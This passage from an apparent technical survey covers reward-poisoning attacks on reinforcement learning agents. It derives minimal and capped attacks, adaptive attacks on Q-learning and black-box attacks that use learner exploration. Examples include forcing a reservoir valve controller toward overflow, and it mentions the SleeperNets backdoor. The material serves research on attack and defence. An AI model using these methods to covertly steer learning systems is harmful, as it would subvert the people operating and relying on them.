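$$\hat r(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) = \bar r(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The attacker may now change the rewards only for actions the target policy would not take, so it changes nothing while the agent follows the target. As in the bandit case, it works by making the alternatives worse.

If rewards are unbounded, this constraint never rules out a target policy. At least for discounted rewards, this follows from reward shaping. For any successful attack, we can define the potential of each state as the amount by which the attack raised the target policy's value there. Shaping with this potential restores the target's original rewards and leaves every Q-value margin unchanged, as the constant potential of 10 did for the swapped rewards in the two-state example.

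### The smallest change

The extra constraint also makes the problem much easier to solve. Since the target's rewards stay the same, so does the value $V(s)$ of following the target. If the attacker lowers the reward for another action $a$ in state $s$ by $\Delta(s,a)$, then $Q(s,a)$ falls by exactly $\Delta(s,a)$, because the agent takes $a$ once and then follows the target.

The target must beat each neighbour policy, which differs from it in one action at one state, by a score margin of $\varepsilon$. The score gap equals the Q-value gap multiplied by the neighbour's occupancy $\mu(s)$ of the state where they differ, so the condition is

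$$\mu(s)\,\big[V(s) - Q(s,a) + \Delta(s,a)\big] \ge \varepsilon.$$

Here $Q$ and $V$ belong to the target policy under the original rewards. Dividing by $\mu(s)$ and rearranging gives

$$\Delta(s,a) \ge Q(s,a) - V(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}.$$

Each condition contains only one unknown, so the attacker can treat every alternative action separately. If the right-hand side is positive, the smallest sufficient reduction is equal to it. Otherwise the attacker can leave that reward alone. The solution is

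$$\Delta^*(s,a) = \left[Q(s,a) - V(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]_+ \quad \text{for } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s).$$

This is the shortfall $\chi_\varepsilon(s,a)$ from the planning problem, written in terms of Q-values. Lowering rewards by this amount gave an upper bound on the cost in the planning problem, and it is exactly optimal when the attacker must leave the target's rewards unchanged. A bandit has only one state, with occupancy 1, so the formula reduces to the attack of Jun and colleagues with known average rewards. If the margin is defined in Q-values, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon/\mu(s)$.

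Every successful attack of this type changes each reward by at least $\Delta^*(s,a)$ in absolute size. Making any change larger never reduces an $\ell_p$ norm, so $\Delta^*$ is optimal in all of them. It also alters the fewest rewards, since any successful attack must alter every reward for which $\Delta^*$ is positive. Changing one action's reward does not reduce the change needed for another's, whereas in the unrestricted problem the attacker could replace one large change with several small ones elsewhere, and the best choice depended on the norm.

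The 2021 black-box paper by Rakhsha and colleagues uses this solution as its white-box baseline, with two small inaccuracies. Its lemma calls an attack feasible only if every reduction is at least $\Delta^*$. This condition wrongly excludes harmless increases in the rewards of actions that already trail by more than the margin, but the optimum is unaffected. The paper also defines scores as full discounted returns, without the factor $1-\gamma$, but keeps the term $\varepsilon/\mu(s)$. On that scale, $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/\mu(s)$ would be enough, so the printed formula gives a larger attack than necessary.

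### The two-state example online

In the two-state example, suppose the target policy is again to move in both states, with a Q-value margin of 1. Under the original rewards, always moving is worth 0, while staying once and then always moving is worth 1. The formula gives $\Delta^* = 1 - 0 + 1 = 2$ for staying in either state, so the attack lowers the reward for staying from 1 to −1.

The table compares this with the swap, which is the smallest unrestricted attack under $\ell_2$. The last column assumes that the agent trains for 10,000 steps and stays on 100 of them. These figures are a worked example and do not come from the papers.

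| Attack | Change to staying | Change to moving | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Total cost over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | −1 | +1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Non-target-only | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 200 |

The restricted attack's largest change to a reward is twice the swap's, but its total change over the whole run is one fiftieth as large. The swap changes the reward by 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, while the restricted attack changes it by 2 each time the agent stays. The restricted attack therefore makes a smaller total change as long as the agent stays on fewer than half of the steps.

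In other MDPs, the largest change can more than double. Under the planning bounds, it can grow by a factor of up to $2/(1-\gamma+\gamma\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the overlap between next-state probabilities. This limit is 20 in the two-state example. An attacker who fears that a defender will notice extreme rewards may therefore prefer to change some of the target's rewards, even though this means changing them throughout training.

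### Bounding deviations by regret

The assumption of 100 deviations needs some justification, since the attacker doesn't control how quickly the agent learns. For an agent that maximises average reward, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* uses the agent's regret to bound the number of deviations. Because the attacker draws its false rewards from a fixed table, the agent faces an ordinary MDP and its usual regret guarantee applies.

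1. Under the poisoned rewards, the target is the best policy. Each time the agent takes another action in state $s$, it loses the Q-value gap, which is at least $\varepsilon/\mu(s)$.
2. When the agent takes the target's action, it loses nothing by this measure.
3. The expected sum of these losses equals the expected regret, apart from a correction for the states in which the agent starts and finishes. The correction is at most $2\|V\|_\infty$, where $V$ is measured relative to the target's average reward.

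Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the largest occupancy that any neighbour policy has in the state where it departs from the target. Every deviation then costs the agent at least $\varepsilon/\mu_{\max}$, so

$$\mathbb E[\text{deviations}] \le \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbb E[\text{regret}] + 2\|V\|_\infty\Big).$$

The attacker changes the reward by at most $\|\Delta^*\|_\infty$ when the learner deviates and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Multiplying the bound on the expected number of deviations by $\|\Delta^*\|_\infty$ bounds the expected total $\ell_1$ cost, and dividing by $T$ bounds the average cost per step. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, both the fraction of steps on which the learner deviates and the average cost tend to zero.

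For UCRL, a learner that acts on the most favourable MDP consistent with its data, Rakhsha and colleagues cite a regret bound of

$$34\,D\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log(T/\delta)},$$

which holds with probability $1-\delta$. $D$ is the MDP's diameter, roughly the time needed to get from any state to any other. The bound on the attacker's total cost therefore grows like $\sqrt{T\log T}$. This is sublinear, but much faster than the $\log T$ of the bandit results. Training for 100 times as long raises the bound a little more than tenfold.

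Such guarantees can take a long time to become informative. In the noisy version of the two-state example, again with a score margin of 0.1, both neighbours have an occupancy of 0.95, the diameter is about 1.05, and the correction term is zero. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on deviations is about $960\sqrt{T\log(20T)}$, which exceeds $T$ until training has run for about 18 million steps. A UCRL learner in such a small environment would probably follow the target policy far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

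The margin plays a different role here than it did for a planning agent, where raising it could only make the attack more expensive. Online, a larger margin makes each deviation cost the attacker more, but it also makes the agent's mistakes more obvious to the agent. Where $\Delta^*$ is positive, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the agent's loss is

$$\frac{\Delta^*(s,a)}{\varepsilon/\mu(s)} = 1 + \frac{\mu(s)\,[Q(s,a)-V(s)]}{\varepsilon}.$$

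In the noisy example, this is 10.5 for a margin of 0.1 and 1.95 for a margin of 1. If regret stayed the same, the larger margin would cut the total cost by about four fifths. But regret usually rises somewhat, because the larger margin spreads the rewards over a wider range. Jun and colleagues found a similar trade-off in bandits. Against UCB with a known number of rounds $T$, an attacker who knows the average rewards does best with a margin that grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$.

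For discounted rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues count suboptimal steps instead of regret. A step is suboptimal if the agent takes an action that no nearly optimal policy would take. If "nearly optimal" means within slightly less than $\varepsilon$ of the best score, the target is the only nearly optimal policy after the attack. The number of deviations from the target then equals the number of suboptimal steps, and the total $\ell_1$ cost is at most that number times $\|\Delta^*\|_\infty$.

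### Experiments and constant exploration

The experiments used the four-state chain and the nine-state navigation task from the planning study, with a margin of 0.1 and 20 runs for each setting. The attacker knew the MDP, an assumption that later work drops, but did not use knowledge of the agent's algorithm. In the 2020 conference paper, the agent used UCRL. The non-target-only attack on rewards made it follow the target policy while the average cost fell towards zero. The unrestricted attacks also taught the target policy, but their total cost grew in proportion to time, as expected from the theory, whether the attacker designed the false rewards by minimising the $\ell_1$ or the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

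The journal version repeated the comparison with joint attacks on rewards and transitions, and added an agent that maximised discounted reward by Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each step. Against UCRL, the average cost of the non-target-only attack and the share of steps on which the agent deviated from the target policy kept falling. Against Q-learning, both fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

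The reason is that the Q-learning agent never stopped exploring. It took a random action with probability 0.001 at every step, however much it had learned. Suppose its Q-value estimates become accurate enough after $N$ steps for the target's action to come out on top in every state. From then on, it deviates only when it explores. With exploration rate $\beta$, the expected number of deviations in $T$ steps is at most

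$$N + \beta\,(T - N).$$

The first term matters less as training continues, but the second grows in proportion to $T$. The average number of deviations per step therefore approaches a level of at most $\beta$, and the attacker must change the reward at each deviation. If the attacker stopped, the agent would gradually learn the true rewards for the other actions and might abandon the target policy.

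In the two-state example, half of the random actions would be to move, so an agent with this exploration rate would stay about once in 2,000 steps. If the attacker changes the reward by 2 for each deviation, the change averages 0.001 per step, or 1,000 in total over a million steps. That is a thousandth of the total change the swap would require, but it still grows linearly with the number of steps. If exploration instead declines like $1/t$, as in the bandit experiments, the number of exploratory steps grows only like $\log T$.

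Both environments are very small, and the published curves cover only two learning algorithms. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show which types of learner are most vulnerable.

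## A limit on each reward change: thresholds and adaptive attacks, 2019 to 2024

An online attacker who leaves the target policy's rewards unchanged can keep the total cost low, but the individual changes may be large. In the two-state example, this attack lowers the reward for staying from 1 to −1. Because extreme changes might attract attention, an attacker may have to keep each one below a cap $\Delta$. Some target policies are then impossible to force, and others take far longer. The cap limits the size of each change, which is different from requiring all rewards to lie in a fixed range.

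### Changes that stay the same throughout training

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, studied a Q-learning agent that minimises costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Their attacker can replace the cost of any state-action pair, but must use the same false cost every time the pair occurs. Huang and Zhu call such attacks "stealthy" because they are hard to detect. Under such an attack, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with different costs, so its Q-values converge to the unique solution of that MDP's Bellman equation, as long as its learning rate shrinks in the usual way.

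As in the batch problem, no Q-value can change by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change to a cost. To force the target policy, the attacker must move the Q-table at least the distance $d$ to the nearest table in which the target policy's actions are best. An attack that changes every cost by less than $(1-\gamma)d$ must therefore fail. Huang and Zhu call the set of false costs this close to the true ones the robust region.

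Their example is a program that operates a valve in a hydroelectric reservoir. There are three water levels, the valve can be open or shut, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. The best policy shuts the valve only at the lowest level. The attacker wants the program to shut it at the highest level too, which would make the reservoir overflow. In the true Q-table, shutting the valve at the highest level is worse than opening it by 35.3. The smallest change that makes the two actions tie moves each value by half of that, or 17.66, so the radius of the robust region is $0.2 \times 17.66 = 3.53$. An attacker who can't change any cost by more than 3.5 therefore can't force this policy.

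This guarantee is very cautious. Huang and Zhu also give exact conditions for success, which are linear inequalities like those of Ng and Russell. If $\tilde c(s,a)$ is the false cost of an action and $\tilde V(s)$ the discounted cost of following the target under the false costs, the attack succeeds exactly when

$$\tilde c(s,a) > \tilde V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s).$$

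Solving these inequalities for the reservoir (a calculation not in the paper) shows that the largest change must exceed 17.66, five times the radius.

Huang and Zhu give a condition under which an attacker who can change costs only in certain states can still force the target policy, whatever the true costs are. The condition depends only on the transitions and the discount factor. In the reservoir example, someone who controls only the costs at the highest level can make the program shut the valve there and open it at both lower levels. With the paper's costs, it is enough to raise the cost of opening the valve at the highest level from −5 to just over 112.7. Shutting the valve then appears less costly at that level. But a program that shuts it there stays at that level and incurs a cost of 30 at every step, so at the lower levels it opens the valve to avoid filling the reservoir.

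Huang and Zhu's follow-up chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), extended the analysis to temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy. The error an attacker can cause in this setting is also at most proportional to the size of the reward changes.

### How far capped changes can move the Q-values

Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom. The change $\delta_t$ at step $t$ can depend on the agent's current Q-table $Q_t$ as well as on the latest transition, provided that $|\delta_t| \le \Delta$. They call an attack adaptive if it uses the Q-table and non-adaptive if it doesn't, as with Huang and Zhu's fixed changes. The attacker minimises the expected number of rounds in which the table disagrees with the target:

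$$\min\ \mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbf 1\big[Q_t \text{ does not make } \pi^\dagger \text{ strictly best}\big].$$

They call an attack feasible if this number is finite. Even then, the attacker may have to alter rewards for as long as training lasts to keep the agent on the target policy.

An adaptive attacker may pay different rewards for the same action at different times, so the usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the attacked agent with two imaginary learners:

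1. Take the sequence of states and actions that the attacked agent goes through. Let a second learner update its own table on the same sequence, but always give it the true reward plus $\Delta$.
2. Both start with the same table. At each update, the second learner receives at least as much reward and expects at least as much from the next state. Its entries therefore never fall below the attacked agent's.
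3. The second learner faces an ordinary MDP in which every reward is $\Delta$ higher. Its table converges to $Q^*$ plus $\Delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$.
4. A third learner that always receives the true reward minus $\Delta$ gives the matching lower bound.

In the long run, then, apart from an error that tends to zero,

$$\big|\,Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\,\big| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

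This is the same limit as Huang and Zhu's, but it holds for every capped attack, even if the Q-values never converge. An attacker can reach the upper limit by adding $\Delta$ to every reward, but this raises all Q-values equally and leaves the policy unchanged. Thresholds based on the limit may therefore be far below what an attacker needs.

### Four thresholds

An attacker can raise one Q-value by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ and lower another by the same amount. If the best action in a state leads another by $g$, the attacker can't reverse their order in the long run unless $\Delta$ is at least $(1-\gamma)g/2$. Let $G$ be the target's largest shortfall:

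$$G = \max_s\big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\big].$$

For a target that names one action per state and isn't already optimal, the first three thresholds are

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\big[\text{lead of the best action over the second best}\big], \qquad \Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,G, \qquad \Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,G.$$

If the cap is below $\Delta_1$, the agent eventually learns the original best policy despite the attack. If the cap is below $\Delta_2$, the attacker can't keep the target in place in every state, but may still stop the agent from settling on the best policy. If the cap is above $\Delta_3$, a fixed attack succeeds. This attack is the construction Ma and colleagues used for their upper bound on batch attacks, with each Q-value shifted by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$. The factors $(1-\gamma)/2$ and $(1+\gamma)/2$ also appear in their bounds.

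The fourth threshold, $\Delta_4$, concerns speed. When the cap on each reward change is above $\Delta_4$, the adaptive attack described below never needs a change larger than the cap. Zhang and colleagues find $\Delta_4$ by simulation and give no formula for it.

### How tight are the thresholds?

The paper doesn't include the two-state example, but the thresholds for it are easy to work out. In both states, staying is better than moving by a margin of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so for the target of always moving, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are 0.05 and $\Delta_3$ is 0.95. The theory therefore guarantees failure below 0.05 and success above 0.95. But the fixed attack described earlier, which changes all four rewards by $x$, works for any $x$ above 0.5.

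The table adds two targets. Its third column gives the exact cap above which a fixed attack works, calculated for this comparison.

| Target | $\Delta_2$ | Cap needed by a fixed attack | $\Delta_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Move from A, stay in B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Reservoir: shut the valve at the highest and lowest levels | 3.53 | 17.66 | 31.8 |

For the second target, the attacker also raises the reward for staying in B. The agent collects that reward forever after moving, so an increase of $x$ is worth $10x$. Moving from A is then worth $9 + 10x$, compared with $9.1 + 8x$ for staying there once more, so moving is better when $x$ exceeds 0.05. The lower threshold is exact for this target, but always moving requires a change ten times larger. Both targets have the same $G$ and the same discount factor, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can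 be exact for both.

Adaptive attacks don't help with the target of always moving if the cap $\Delta$ is below 0.5. Suppose the agent's table agreed with the target from some round onwards. The agent would then expect to move at every later step, earning at most $\Delta$ each time, so its Q-values for moving would end up no higher than $10\Delta$. Staying once earns at least $1-\Delta$, so if $m$ is the lowest Q-value for moving in the long run, staying is worth at least $1-\Delta+0.9m$. The table can therefore agree with the target only if $m$ is at least $10(1-\Delta)$, which is above the $10\Delta$ limit when $\Delta$ is below 0.5.

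The upper threshold can be lowered for any task that never ends. The attacker lowers the reward for every non-target action by $G/2$. It changes the reward for the target's action in each state by that state's shortfall minus $G/2$, plus a tiny amount to break ties. The value of every state then falls by the same amount, which affects all actions equally, and the target's action is best in every state. A fixed attack therefore works whenever the cap exceeds $G/2$, which is halfway between $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$.

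### Why fixed attacks can be slow

A feasible attack may still take an impractically long time. Zhang and colleagues prove that their fixed attack needs at most on the order of $L^5$ disagreeing rounds. Here $L$ is the covering time, roughly the number of steps the agent takes to try every action in every state. For an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent with a constant exploration rate $\varepsilon$, the covering time can grow exponentially with the number of states.

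Their main example is a chain of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to move right as usual, except at the left end, where it should keep walking into the wall. The agent has to reach the left end to learn this. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that prefers to move right goes left on only 5% of its steps, and each additional state makes the journey about 19 times as long. Solving the recursion in the paper's appendix gives the average journey for an agent that starts next to the goal, which is 20 steps with two states besides the goal, 420 with three and 8,040 with four.

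A fixed attack has no good way to avoid this delay. The target policy includes moving right in the middle of the chain, so the false rewards must make that the best action there. As the agent learns these rewards, it makes fewer visits to the one state where it still has something to learn.

### Adapting to the learner

An adaptive attacker can first teach the agent a temporary policy that takes it to the left-hand end, then replace that policy. The fast adaptive attack of Zhang and colleagues combines two ideas.

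The first is to correct the agent's table one update at a time. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, Q-learning with learning rate $\alpha$ replaces the entry by

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r_t + \delta_t + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a')\Big).$$

The attacker chooses $\delta_t$ and knows every other term in this formula. If the agent has taken the desired action, the attacker makes the reward large enough to rank that action highest. If not, it makes the reward low enough to rank the action taken below the desired one. This takes at most $|A|/(1-\varepsilon)$ visits to a state on average.

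Such corrections can be large. In the two-state example, suppose the agent has learned the true values, 10 for staying and 9 for moving, and stays in A. To lower the entry for staying to 8.9, the attacker must change the reward by −2.2 if the learning rate is 0.5 and by −11 if it is 0.1. The fast attack therefore needs a higher cap than the fixed one.

The second idea is navigation. The attacker ranks the states it cares about by their distance from the start and begins with the farthest. It teaches the agent a route to that state, then the target action there. Next it teaches a route to the second-farthest state, without changing what the agent has learned in the farthest one. The order matters because if the attacker first taught the agent to move right from the second state of the chain, the agent could then reach the left-hand end only by exploring.

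If the attacker cares about $k$ states, the expected number of disagreeing rounds is at most

$$k\,\frac{|S||A|H}{1-\varepsilon} + \frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{k} D_\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the maximum length of an episode and $D_\varepsilon$ is the longest average time the agent needs to get from one state to another when it follows the best route but still explores. In grid worlds $D_\varepsilon$ grows no faster than $|S|^2$. If $H$ is also proportional to $|S|$ or smaller, the only exponential part of the bound is $(|A|/\varepsilon)^k$.

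With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is $20^k$, which is 8,000 for three target states and about $10^{13}$ for ten. The bound is polynomial in the number of states only if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $|S|$. The bound is therefore useful for an attacker who wants to change the agent's behaviour in a few states, but not for one who prescribes an action in every state of a large environment.

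### Results on the chain

For the five-state chain, Zhang and colleagues calculated that $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are both 0.0069 and $\Delta_3$ is 0.132, and found by simulation that $\Delta_4$ is 1. They ran each attack 1,000 times, for 100,000 steps each time, and counted the rounds in which the agent's table did not match the target.

| Attack | Cap on each change | Average disagreeing rounds |
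|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast adaptive | 1 | 30.4 |

Most of the 9,430 rounds were probably spent waiting for the agent to reach the left-hand end, since getting there takes about 8,000 steps on average. The difference between the two attacks isn't explained by their different caps. Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to search for better attacks at caps from 0.1 to 1. A higher cap helped the fixed attacks only slightly, while the best adaptive attack needed 13 rounds at a cap of 1. At a cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. All the attacks still appeared to work at that cap, although it is below both $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$.

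In a second experiment, they varied the length of the chain from 3 to 12 states and set the cap at 2. The number of disagreeing rounds grew roughly exponentially for the best fixed attack they found and linearly for the adaptive attacks, which is slower growth than the theory guarantees.

The agent in these experiments was unusually easy to steer. Its learning rate stayed at 0.9 throughout training, so a single false reward almost completely replaced its earlier estimate of an action's value. The feasibility theorems assume a learning rate that shrinks over time. With such a rate, an attacker would need much larger reward changes to overturn an established estimate in one step.

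An adaptive attack also lacks the consistency that Huang and Zhu required, because it can give different rewards for the same move. In an environment without random rewards, a defender who kept a record would notice the differences.

### Environments in which even the best attack is slow

In related work on teaching, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, asked how quickly anyone could force a policy on a Q-learning agent. Their weakest teacher controls only the rewards, like the attacker here, but has no cap and can stop the training once the agent has learned the target. In the hardest environments, the number of steps the teacher needs is on the order of

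$$|S||A|H\left(\frac{1}{p_{\min}(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of moves needed to reach the most remote state and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability.

The proof uses an environment with a long corridor, in which one wrong action or unlucky transition sends the agent to a dead end until the episode finishes. An attacker can use rewards to teach the agent to go down the corridor, but can't stop it from exploring or change the transition probabilities. In a ten-step corridor where each move succeeds with probability 0.5 and the agent explores 10% of the time, it gets through about once in 2,900 attempts. Adaptive attacks are therefore slow in some environments.

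The same formula is also an upper bound, and it covers targets that prescribe an action in every state. In a 10 × 10 grid with reliable moves and a start in one corner, the most remote state is 18 moves away, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the last factor is only about 6.7. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues avoid the factor $(|A|/\varepsilon)^k$ by teaching the states in an order where the routes to later states never pass through states already taught. Only the earlier bound therefore requires target states to be few, not adaptive attacks in general. Their paper leaves open what happens when the teacher's rewards are limited, as they are under a cap.

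### The attacker's problem as a Markov decision process

Neither the fixed nor the fast adaptive attack is necessarily the best possible under a given cap. To look for better ones, Zhang and colleagues treat the attacker as a reinforcement learning agent in its own MDP. The state consists of the victim's latest transition, the true reward and the victim's Q-table, and the action is the change to the reward. In each round, the attacker is penalized by the total amount by which the values of the target's actions fall short of those of other actions in the victim's Q-table. This gives it a more gradual signal than a count of the rounds in which the victim's policy disagrees with the target.

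They solved this problem approximately with TD3, an algorithm that trains neural networks to choose continuous actions. On its own, TD3 did not teach the victim all the target actions in any of four tests. It did much better when it started from the fast adaptive attack and learned to adjust that attack. On a 10 × 10 grid, this combination cut the time needed for one of the targets from about 1,000 steps to 500.

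McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to compute an optimal attack exactly. Their attacker can change the state or the victim's observation, action or reward, within limits such as a cap on each change. They model the attacker's problem as an MDP that divides each time step into four parts, one for each kind of change, and whose state includes what has happened so far within the step. To force a target policy, they give the attacker a reward of 1 whenever the victim's action matches the target. If the environment has finitely many possible rewards, standard planning methods find an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the victim's policy.

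The basic result assumes that the victim follows a fixed policy and doesn't learn from its rewards, so changing them can't alter its actions. Reward poisoning requires the extension to victims that remember a finite amount of their past. The attacker's state then has to include the victim's memory, and the computation is polynomial in the size of the victim's policy, written as a list of responses to every possible memory.

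A Q-learning agent that rounds its Q-values fits this description in principle, since its table serves as its memory, but the list of possible tables would be enormous. If the agent in the two-state example stored four Q-values between 0 and 20 to one decimal place, it would have about 1.6 billion possible tables. With ten states and two actions, there would be about $10^{46}$. The exact method is therefore impractical for all but the smallest learners. In their experiments, McMahan and colleagues attacked a fixed policy through its observations, states and actions, and did not test attacks on rewards.

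Later attacks use the learner's current estimates for other goals. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes a backdoor attack, meant to make the agent take the attacker's chosen action only in states that contain a trigger. The attacker uses the agent's current value estimates to set false rewards so that later consequences cancel out in those states. This makes the chosen action best whenever the trigger is present and leaves the agent's best policy elsewhere unchanged.

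## Attacking without knowing the environment, 2021 to 2026

The attackers in the previous sections knew the MDP or could estimate it from the learner's own data. Rakhsha and colleagues suggested in 2020 that later work relax this assumption. Their 2021 paper gives the example of a seller on a shopping site who uses fake reviews and purchases to promote a product. The seller can influence the rewards of the site's ranking algorithm but knows little about the market or the algorithm.

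### What the attacker is missing

The smallest attack that leaves rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged lowers the reward for every other action by $[Q(s,a)-V(s)+\varepsilon/\mu(s)]_+$. An attacker can apply it without knowing the true reward function, by subtracting this amount from whatever reward arrives. Calculating the amount is harder, because $Q$ and $V$ depend on both the rewards and the transitions, and the occupancy $\mu$ depends on the transitions.

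Overestimating this amount is much less serious than underestimating it, because a larger reduction still works and only makes each deviation from the target more expensive. An attacker who knows only the range of the rewards, $R_{\text{range}}$, and the smallest occupancy any policy has in any state, $\mu_{\min}$, could therefore subtract the same safe amount for every non-target action:

$$\frac{R_{\text{range}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}.$$

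The first term is the largest possible difference between two values. In the noisy two-state example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the target is to move in both states with a score margin of 0.1. The safe amount is just over 11, while an attacker who knew the MDP would subtract only 1.11. When rewards are unbounded, an attacker can therefore still succeed without knowing the MDP, but the changes can be about ten times as large.

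### Making the learners explore

Rakhsha and colleagues designed an attack that first gathers the missing information about the environment. In their setting, $L$ learners train one after another in the same environment, for $T$ steps each. The learners might be personal assistants that adapt to different users. The attacker sees the true rewards before changing them, and must already know the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and a bound on the reward noise.

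The learners can use any algorithm that meets two conditions with high probability. The number of clearly suboptimal actions, $\text{Subopt}(T)$, must grow more slowly than $T$, and the learner must find a policy within $\alpha$ of the best by the end of training.

The attacker can't choose the learners' actions, so it has to give them a reason to try every action in every state. It replaces every reward for the first few learners with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. All policies are then equally good, but a learner can discover this only by trying them. If it rarely took action $a$ in state $s$, its record would look much the same whether that action's average reward was one half, slightly more or slightly less. Every nearly optimal policy would take the action if the average were slightly more than one half, and none would if it were slightly less. The learner would therefore be wrong in one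 of these two environments too often to satisfy its own guarantee, so it must try the action often enough to tell them apart.

The randomness matters. A constant reward would also make all policies equal, but a learner that knew the rewards were free of noise could check each action once and stop. Detecting a small bias in a coin takes many tosses, roughly 100 for a bias of 0.1 and 10,000 for a bias of 0.01. Let $g$ be the smallest occupancy of $s$ among policies that take $a$ there. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that each learner tries the pair at least on the order of

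$$\left(\frac{g}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

times, apart from logarithmic factors. Learners that are ten times as accurate are thus guaranteed to supply a hundred times as much data. The constants are small, however. With $g = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.01$, a one in a million chance that the learner misses its accuracy target and a 1% chance that the bound fails, the guarantee is only about seven visits per learner.

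This result also answered an open question about exploration without an attacker. Researchers had shown that one algorithm explores a whole MDP when all rewards are the same, and had asked whether other no-regret learners could too.

### One attack for every plausible environment

After each exploring learner, the attacker estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for every state-action pair, with a margin of error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of observations. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of all MDPs within these margins. With high probability, it contains the true one. The attacker then looks for reductions $\Delta$ that would work in all of them:

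$$\min_\Delta\ \|\Delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases}\pi^\dagger \text{ beats every other policy by } \varepsilon \text{ under } (\tilde R-\Delta,\tilde P) & \text{for every } (\tilde R,\tilde P)\in\mathcal M,\\ \Delta(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) = 0 & \text{for every } s.\end{cases}$$

Each MDP in the set has its own minimum reduction for each action, so a solution has to be at least as large as the largest of these minimums. Rakhsha and colleagues use a slightly cruder formula that is easier to compute:

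$$\hat\Delta(s,a) = \left[Q_{\text{high}}(s,a) - V_{\text{low}}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}(s)}\right]_+.$$

The subscripts denote the highest and lowest values across $\mathcal M$. The three extremes may come from different MDPs, so $\hat\Delta$ always satisfies the constraints but may be larger than necessary. The attacker finds the extremes by robust policy evaluation, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation with the most or least favourable reward and transitions that the data allow. The same method gives the lowest occupancy when the reward is set to 1 in state $s$ and 0 in all others.

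For example, suppose $Q(s,a)$ exceeds $V(s)$ by 1, the occupancy is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The white-box reduction is 1.2. If the data are also consistent with a Q-value 0.3 higher, a value 0.2 lower and an occupancy of 0.4, the robust reduction is $1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$.

Exploration ends when the margins of error are small enough to guarantee that no reduction exceeds the white-box one by more than a chosen amount $m$. A smaller $m$ allows smaller reductions in the later attack, but the number of observations needed grows like $1/m^2$. It also grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 10,000.

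### The cost of missing knowledge

Rakhsha and colleagues bound the average reward change per step across all the learners, plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each departure from the target. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-4p$, the cost is at most

$$\frac{k_0}{L}\Big(\|R\|_\infty + \sigma\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{2k_0T}{p}} + 1 + \lambda\Big) \;+\; \big(\|\Delta^*\|_\infty + \lambda + m\big)\,\frac{\text{Subopt}(T)}{T}.$$

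The first term covers exploration. At most $k_0$ of the $L$ learners receive random rewards, so exploration takes up at most $k_0/L$ of training. The bracket bounds the cost of an exploration step, where the true reward is at most its largest average, $\|R\|_\infty$, plus noise of size $\sigma$, the false reward is at most 1, and the learner may also depart from the target.

The second term covers the remaining learners. Without $m$, it would be the white-box bound with the penalty $\lambda$ included. Not knowing the environment therefore adds an exploration phase and up to $m$ per deviation. The theorem requires $\mu_{\min}$ to be positive, so every policy must visit every state, and $\alpha$ to be less than about a third of $\mu_{\min}$.

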